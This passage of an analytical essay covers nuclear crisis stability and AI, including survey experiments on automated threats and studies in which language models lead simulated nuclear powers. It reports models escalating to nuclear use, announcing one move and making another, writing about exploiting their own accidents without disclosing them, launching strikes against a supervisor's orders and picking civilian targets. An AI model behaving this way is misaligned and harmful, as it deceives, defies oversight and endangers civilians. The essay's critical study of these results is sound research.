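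In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear forces on higher readiness. The advisory board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger". But the National Security Archive (2015), which spent 12 years trying to obtain the board's report before succeeding, acknowledges that policymakers and historians disagree vehemently about the war scare. The CIA had concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, and Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces during the exercise, said he never got close to launching. The documents establish that Soviet intelligence took the threat seriously, but not that Able Archer nearly started a nuclear war.

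### Are automated threats more believable?

Nobody has openly used an automated nuclear threat to win a dispute, so the American political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the others, he threatens to respond to such an attack by immediately launching at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries. Either Putin keeps control of the launch, or an AI system launches automatically when Russian sensors detect an attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the order is real and, if there is an automated system, that it is on.

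All participants read the vague warning first. Members of the public then read one of the two nuclear threats, chosen at random, while members of parliament read both in random order. In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz stressed that a computer would make the final decision. They removed this wording from the other two studies to make the test harder.

These are the effects of automating the threat, compared with leaving Putin in control:

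| | 800 members of the public (September 2023) | About 1,060 members of the public (February 2024) | 117 members of parliament (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

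The politicians' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to interpret. They put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at 38.5 per cent if Putin controlled the launch and 39.1 per cent if a machine did, yet they were less willing to defy the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters, but the experiment didn't test either explanation. The drop in support was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale (*p* about 0.04). With three outcomes to compare, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in nine, if the outcomes were independent.

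Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, 35 per cent of participants thought a Russian nuclear strike more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not. Support for using missiles or aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. But explicit threats also made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending, and automation didn't add significantly to either effect.

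The design probably overstates how useful a real system would be. Participants knew for certain that the machine was on, but a real government would struggle to prove this to an enemy without revealing how the system worked. Answering a survey is also very different from deciding during a war whether to risk London. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that other governments may be tempted by such systems, but don't recommend them. The results support this warning, though only weakly for politicians.

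### What the payoffs leave out

The mathematical psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who later won a well-known prisoner's dilemma tournament with tit for tat, attacked this style of reasoning in his 1964 book *Strategy and Conscience*. He argued that strategists' calculations look like neutral science because the moral choices are hidden in the payoffs. He also objected to giving probabilities to events that have never happened, since there are no past cases to check them against.

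The first-strike game is open to both criticisms. Its figure of 60 for a first strike counts only the attacker's own losses, which implicitly values enemy lives at zero. If the leaders add 50 for the enemy civilians they would kill, the loss rises to 110 and a first strike is never worth it, even if they are certain that the enemy is about to attack. With the better targeting, the loss rises from 20 to 70, so the threshold rises from 20 to 70 per cent. Nobody could show from experience whether the true chance of an attack in a crisis was 15 or 25 per cent, yet under the original threshold of 20 per cent, the leaders should strike first if it was 25 but not if it was 15.

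Schelling had a good answer to part of this. His main conclusion, that forces which can survive an attack make a crisis safer, doesn't depend on the exact payoffs. Whatever they are, a side has less reason to strike first when doing so would do it more harm. His models also showed why governments might cooperate with people they hated. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a 1960 essay reprinted in *Dædalus* in 2005, Schelling argued that working with potential enemies to prevent surprise attacks could improve a country's own military position. Writing down payoffs also lets critics object to them, which is harder when a general just says that a war would be worth it.

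Rapoport's criticism is stronger when a machine uses the numbers, because a program that decides whether to recommend a launch needs a specific threshold. A reader can learn from Schelling's argument without accepting one. Somebody has to choose the program's threshold in advance, and the officers who receive the recommendation may never see how much weight that person gave to enemy civilians.

### Whether AI could make a crisis safer

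There is a serious case for using AI in nuclear systems. Better analysis of sensor data could reduce false alarms, detect real attacks earlier and give leaders more time to think. AI could also find weaknesses in a country's own command networks before an enemy does, and help verify arms control treaties from satellite images. In the model of mutual fear, cutting the initial chance of an attack from 10 to 5 per cent lowers the eventual level in the middle column from 40 to 24 per cent.

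Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system because new weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, leave so little time to react. But a country with submarines that can survive a first strike can wait until it is sure it is under attack before retaliating. Protecting those submarines would therefore bring much of the same benefit without the risk of an automatic launch.

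Reducing false alarms could make accidental war more likely if officers come to trust the alarms too much. If a system produces one false alarm a year and officers stop 99 per cent of them, one gets through every 100 years on average. If AI cuts false alarms to one every ten years, but officers who have learned to trust the system stop only 85 per cent, one gets through about every 67 years. These rates are invented, but they show why engineers have to test the officers and the machine together.

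Hackers might interfere with such systems too. In wargames that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, many players who could exploit a weakness in an enemy's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

The largest danger may come from AI that works well. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, raises the possibility that AI could make the oceans "transparent", allowing a country to track its enemy's submarines. That would make striking first less risky, as better targeting did in the first example. Even if a government built such a system only to protect its own coast, its rival would have to consider that the system could also support a first strike. AI that protects a country's own forces or checks a warning is therefore much more likely to be stabilising than AI that finds the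 other side's missiles.

Governments may also want advice from AI in a crisis. Kenneth Payne has explored this use by putting language models in charge of simulated nuclear powers. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that, for now, the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though efforts to protect nuclear command networks from cyber-attacks continue.

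### Promises to keep people in control

France, the United Kingdom and the United States affirmed the need for human control over nuclear weapons in a joint document in 2022, during a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (War on the Rocks, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). Russia, whose predecessor, the Soviet Union, built Perimeter, is not on Schwartz and Horowitz's list of countries that have made such commitments.

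Diplomats tried to bring Russia into talks on AI and nuclear weapons before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that China, Russia and the United States were discussing an agreement to control the use of AI in the nuclear field. The declaration the three presidents issued on 19 November doesn't mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that the declaration includes no steps for limiting or managing nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear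 arsenals, had expired in February.

The promise Bessent described was only oral, so at the end of 2026 the 2024 statement was still the clearest joint commitment by China and the United States on AI and nuclear weapons. It has no means of verification or enforcement. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a weak source for such claims, reports that in December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems, and that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution.

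A government could keep its promise and still leave a great deal to machines, because the Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning that leads to it. The partly automatic version of Perimeter might satisfy the wording because an officer made the last decision, even though that officer could have been cut off in a bunker with little information beyond the system's own readings. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the US and China can't use the same words for different levels of automation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposes that only people should be able to start AI-enabled cyber-attacks on the other side's nuclear command systems.

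*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* recommends a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch, modelled on the regulation of civil nuclear power. The limit would cover the warning system and the officers as well as the final decision. But it would take about 30,000 years without an accident to show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers would have to estimate it from the failure rates of the separate parts, including the people, and neither government is likely to let the other inspect those parts.

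## Language models as leaders in simulated nuclear crises

A language model that plays a national leader in a simulated crisis takes in a description of the crisis and produces a reply word by word, and the reply names a move. It does not calculate the move from rules and payoffs, as the poker program Libratus did when it computed how often to bluff.

Those replies depend on the model's training, which has two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, including a lot of writing about war and strategy. In the second, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers and engineers adjust it to give more answers like the ones people preferred. Neither stage assigns a payoff to losing a city or giving up a province. In a wargame, the model's aims come from this training and from the prompt, the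 written description of its role and task. If the prompt's only instruction is that the model's country must win, the training determines how much anything else counts.

A model's choices also vary from one run to the next, like those of a player using a mixed strategy. But nobody has calculated the probability of each choice to make the model hard to exploit, and rewording the prompt can change those probabilities.

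### The first simulations

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published a wargame that many later studies build on. Elbaum and Panter, who reused its design, describe it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). One language model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country picked from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a language model described the consequences. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyber-attack or no incident. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

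Rivera's team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated at the start, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and the researchers found no way to predict sudden escalations. Fujimoto and Benz add that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare, though they appeared with most of the models. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained with RLHF, was the worst of the five.

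These results lacked a comparison with human players. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices considerably.

### Payne's crisis game

Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who had already run the prisoner's dilemma tournaments between language models, built a longer and more detailed game for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Each game had two nuclear powers, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

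The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), but State Beta has far more troops. The prompt describes Alpha's president as cautious and worried about looking weak, and Beta's premier as cunning and unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk.

On each turn, a model first assesses the situation and its opponent, then predicts the opponent's next move. Finally, it issues a signal, which announces what it intends to do, and chooses an action, which may be different. Both sides act at the same time. The options form a ladder of 30 steps, based on one that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Payne gave each step a number but showed the models only the descriptions:

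| Part of the ladder | Options | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender | 8 | −5 to −95 |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 1 | 0 |
| Diplomatic and economic pressure, then conventional war | 11 | 3 to 100 |
| Nuclear warnings, ending with a limited strike | 5 | 125 to 450 |
| Wider nuclear strikes and threats against cities | 4 | 575 to 950 |
| Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | 1 | 1,000 |

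Each action at 125 or above has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going wrong, in which case the program replaces it with one that is one to three steps higher. The side that chose the action learns that this was an accident, while the other side sees only the result.

### Nuclear use in 20 of 21 games

Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. These are the shares of those appearances in which it reached each level:

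| | Nuclear signals (125 or more) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Strategic threats (850 or more) | Full nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Press accounts often say that nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. Payne gives that figure twice, once for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and once for games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting. Both figures are consistent with the rest of the paper. Only one of the 42 appearances had no nuclear signal, so both sides signalled in 20 of the 21 games. In GPT-5.2's game against itself, neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns, so at most 20 games had tactical use.

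The second figure is probably slightly too high as a measure of what the models chose. If it counts every action valued at 450 or more, as its label suggests, it includes two steps that are only threats. Models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The table also includes accidents, at least in its last column. GPT-5.2 twice reached full nuclear war because the accident rule raised its choices, 950 in one game and 725 in the other, to 1,000. (Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose 1,000, but the main text contradicts this.) Only Gemini chose full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game whose prompt warned of an imminent enemy attack.

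No model chose any of the eight concessions, though models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

After a nuclear signal or strike, the opponent chose a less escalatory action on its next turn only 25 per cent of the time. Payne concludes that deterrence mostly failed. Confirming that would also require knowing how often opponents stepped down after ordinary moves.

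### Signals and accidents

Payne found that Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of the escalation ladder. In the middle of the ladder, it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases. He interprets this as building trust and then exploiting it. GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini's half the time.

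"Deception" may be too strong a word for some of this. According to the paper's description of a turn, neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted, so a false signal couldn't mislead the opponent about the current move and could affect only the sender's reputation. For example, GPT-5.2 announced exactly the action it took when it chose 725, but Gemini couldn't see the announcement until both had acted. Payne presents this choice as the climax of a deceptive build-up.

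Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The side responsible was prompted to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever explained that an escalation had been unintended. Opponents treated accidents as deliberate. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 all wrote at some point about using their own accidents to their advantage, for instance because the other side might now think them more reckless than they were. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents is useful only if a government that has had an accident chooses to report it.

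### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

Three of Payne's seven scenarios had no deadline beyond the general limit of 40 turns. The other four ended after 12 to 20 turns, and the models knew this. GPT-5.2 did badly in the first kind and well in the second:

| Wins and losses against other models | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |

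News reports quote GPT-5.2's win rates of 0 per cent without a deadline and 75 per cent with one. These rates come from only four and eight games respectively, and if GPT-5.2 had been equally good in both kinds, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Its behaviour changed more clearly than its results. The highest level it reached in a game was typically 175, the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one.

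In a contest over mineral deposits, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would take everything, according to the prompt. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike, and won.

A player with a stable character can also behave like this. Suppose a losing leader has a 10 per cent chance each turn of recovering by ordinary means, while a nuclear strike would win half the time. If only winning counts, and waiting carries no risk of an earlier defeat, the leader should hold the strike back while another turn remains. On the last turn, the leader should launch, because a 50 per cent chance is better than a 10 per cent chance. This changes if the leader also values avoiding the use of nuclear weapons. If the leader values that at more than 0.4 of the value of a victory, launching isn't worthwhile even on the last turn.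 In Payne's game, both sides' forces wore down after nuclear fighting, but this no longer mattered on the last turn.

Payne suspects that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that holds until defeat is otherwise certain. He points out that even then GPT-5.2 stopped short of the top step and described its 725 strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". He acknowledges that he can't confirm this explanation without access to OpenAI's training data. The explanation fits the earlier finding that the one model without RLHF escalated most.

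The deadlines may not be the whole cause, because the scenarios also differed in their stories. In one deadline scenario, the models read that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another, that all options must be considered because defeat would destroy the nation. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. To do so, he would have to run the same scenario with and without a time limit.

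### A score that punished concessions

A simpler explanation for the unused concessions is that the rules penalised them. After each turn, the side with the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two steps. If Beta attacked at 70 and Alpha returned to its pre-crisis positions (0), the gap was 70. If Alpha instead made a small concession (−5), the gap was 75 and Alpha lost more territory. A concession could help Alpha only if it led Beta to step down later, and Beta's score gave it no reason to.

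The game also could not end in a settlement. It stopped when one side had gained enough territory, surrendered or run out of turns, or when both sides launched a full nuclear attack at once. A side could choose a ceasefire, but it lost ground if the other side was advancing. GPT-5.2 wrote that territory was "the only victory metric". A side that destroyed its enemy's cities without suffering the same attack in return could still win, and the score did not count deaths. This is very close to Wiener's nominal victory on points.

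The models didn't receive the numbers on the ladder, but they received updates on the balance of territory from turn to turn. The prompts also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, three allies would reconsider their alliances if the leader backed down. In another, a declining power that gave way would face challenges around the world.

The rules don't fully explain the models' behaviour, because the three models played differently under the same rules. In the scenario that warned of an imminent nuclear attack, Gemini launched everything within four turns in one game. Claude opened another game by returning to its pre-crisis positions, reasoning that the intelligence might be wrong, and still won. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost to every other model because it held back, so it wasn't simply playing for the highest score.

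Payne describes the models as having recognisable characters, with Claude a "calculating hawk" and Gemini a "madman". Some of Gemini's statements about the value of being unpredictable may owe more to the prompt than to its character, because the prompt described Beta's premier in those terms. Payne replies that each model played both countries and kept its style. That is a reasonable answer, but 14 appearances over seven scenarios leave few cases to compare.

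### Training texts or objectives

Panda and Reddie blame the texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy, by Schelling, Kahn and others, are mostly about threats and resolve. There is much less writing on how to keep a conventional war from turning nuclear, or how to stop a nuclear war after the first few strikes. A model trained on this material has seen many arguments for escalating and few for stepping back, so they find it unsurprising that models escalate. They suggest that strategists should now write with the knowledge that future models will learn from their work. (They also credit Payne with the idea that RLHF makes models more inclined to escalate, but his hypothesis is nearly the reverse.)

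League and Dawson had expected escalation too, but didn't find it at first. They simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which AI players described their moves in their own words and chose their own aims. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

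This suggests that the objective matters more than the training texts, since the texts were the same in all three versions. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't decide between the two explanations from their results. Their game also left out the fixed goals in Payne's game and replaced its menu with free choice, so they don't know which difference kept the first two versions calm.

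The two explanations could both be true. The texts may supply the arguments for using nuclear weapons, while the objective determines whether the model has a reason to use those arguments. An experiment could test the explanations separately by giving several models the same objective, then giving one model several objectives, with enough runs of each to measure the difference.

### One model in three tests

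*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) made the incentive to launch as strong as possible. Each of nine models advised a nuclear power in a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds were fixed in advance, and the model chose only the last move. Launching guaranteed victory and ruled out retaliation. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win, and it didn't mention civilians or ethics.

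A program that played the game's equilibrium strategy and valued only winning would launch whenever it wasn't already certain to win. GPT-5.2 launched in all of its English runs, even when its side was certain to win without a strike. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when it was losing badly, but never when the sides were level or it was ahead, so its training had given it some reason for restraint that wasn't in the game's rules.

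Touchent also translated the prompt. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. He then kept the prompt in English and put Sonnet in the lead. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. This supports Panda and Reddie's view that the texts matter, since Japanese writing about nuclear weapons gives much more attention to the victims. But five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. The instruction to reason in English also had a large effect by itself, since Sonnet had launched in only 40 per cent of runs in the same position without it.

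Other tests have found far less nuclear use. In an earlier study by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models made single decisions in geopolitical scenarios, choosing whether to negotiate, match the opponent or escalate. They escalated once in more than 700 decisions.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. Experts at CSIS wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models from American and Chinese companies answered every version of each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but threatened to use it in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

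GPT-5.2 took part in this test as well as Payne's and Touchent's:

| Test | Set-up | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, no score | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns, territory decides | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | 12 to 20 turns, territory decides | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent | One move, launching always wins | 93–100% of runs, depending on language and position |

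Part of the gap between the first row and Payne's results arises because the first row counts decisions and Payne's results count games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of its decisions, independently each time, would use them at least once in 28 per cent of such games. That is still far below eight out of eight, so the rest of the gap must come from differences between the tests, such as the score, the deadline and an opponent who keeps escalating. A claim that GPT-5.2 is dangerous or restrained in a nuclear crisis therefore means little without details of the prompt's instructions and how the game ended.

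### Two simple ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations (an American think tank), tried to make a model escalate less without retraining it. They tested a small model, Mistral-7B, in the neutral scenario from Rivera's wargame. They expected the model to be hard to restrain because its makers had done little safety training. They ran each version of the game ten times, and with the usual settings the average escalation score was 6.37.

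| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness setting lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Randomness setting lowered to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| About 50 words of advice on how escalation happens | | 8% |
| Instruction to think about avoiding unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the last instruction, nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten runs to none. Asking the model to work out its own way to reduce the risk worked much better than telling it what researchers know about escalation.

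The randomness setting, which engineers call temperature, controls how often a model departs from its most likely words. Lowering it helps only if the most likely choice is a peaceful one. Suppose the decision comes down to a single word. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut a 10 per cent chance of launching to about 1 per cent, but it would raise a 90 per cent chance to about 99 per cent. A lower temperature would therefore not help with GPT-5.2 in Touchent's game. Jensen and colleagues also found that consistent models aren't necessarily restrained. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and chose nuclear use most often.

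Elbaum and Panter's results are encouraging, but they don't justify the conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. Later studies, such as Touchent's, have confirmed with newer models that a sentence or two in the prompt can change the outcome a great deal, but in either direction. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences, one saying that the state's survival was at stake and the other raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. With these additions, DeepSeek's model chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 chose them 4.2 points more often. Staff under pressure in a real crisis might well write such sentences without meaning to influence the answer.

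Models don't always follow instructions meant to restrain them. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't solve the problem.

### What the simulations show about advice

Nobody in these studies proposes letting a language model command nuclear forces. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having said in some form that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A model is more likely to influence a crisis by drafting the assessments and options that leaders see, and the simulations provide some direct evidence about this use.

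In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would therefore learn very little, and would have no sign that the next answer might be completely different.

The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the eight models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. The difference may reflect the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. For example, a quarter of the models' explanations of their choices for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

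*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested language models' advice on which targets to strike in a conventional war. In 90 simulated crises, all three models selected some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5, and the models accepted more harm to civilians as the crises went on. An armed force's choice of model is therefore likely to affect how much its plans endanger civilians.

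These tests used models that anyone can buy, and a military version with its own training, documents and instructions may behave differently. Armed forces would have to repeat the tests on the system they use, with the deadlines and objectives it would face. Scale AI, which worked with CSIS on the nuclear benchmark, also supplies planning software to the Pentagon, so it has a commercial interest in how governments judge such systems. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) says that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

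### Why governments may act differently

Panda and Reddie point out that human players bring to a wargame beliefs and attitudes to risk shaped by their careers, and can explain their thinking afterwards. A model's written reasons are less reliable evidence of why it chose a move. Payne had his models write their assessments before they decided, but GPT-5.2 often accurately described the danger it faced and then did little about it.

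A government isn't a single player either. Its leader hears from ministers and generals who disagree, and depends on officers who may hesitate, as Petrov did in 1983. The government can telephone the enemy, consult allies, delay, or offer a secret concession that lets both sides claim success. Payne's models had none of these options in that form. Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers in a small sample of questions, and the models' alternatives were often combinations, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In the arms control questions, every model that rejected the list answered with cooperation that had conditions attached.

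Real leaders would also have to live with the result. Payne suggests that fear of nuclear war restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models may lack anything equivalent. But he also raises the possibility that people are less restrained than the record suggests, though the simulations can't settle this. Historians can study only crises that ended without a nuclear exchange, and leaders under worse pressure might have behaved more like his models.

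Researchers could at least test how closely models resemble people in the same exercise. Jensen and colleagues have not yet collected human answers to their questions, but list this as future work. Lamparth's team made such a comparison in 2024, but with older models and without nuclear weapons. Even a close match would leave some doubt about real crises because, as League and Dawson point out, wargames push human players towards action more strongly than real life does.
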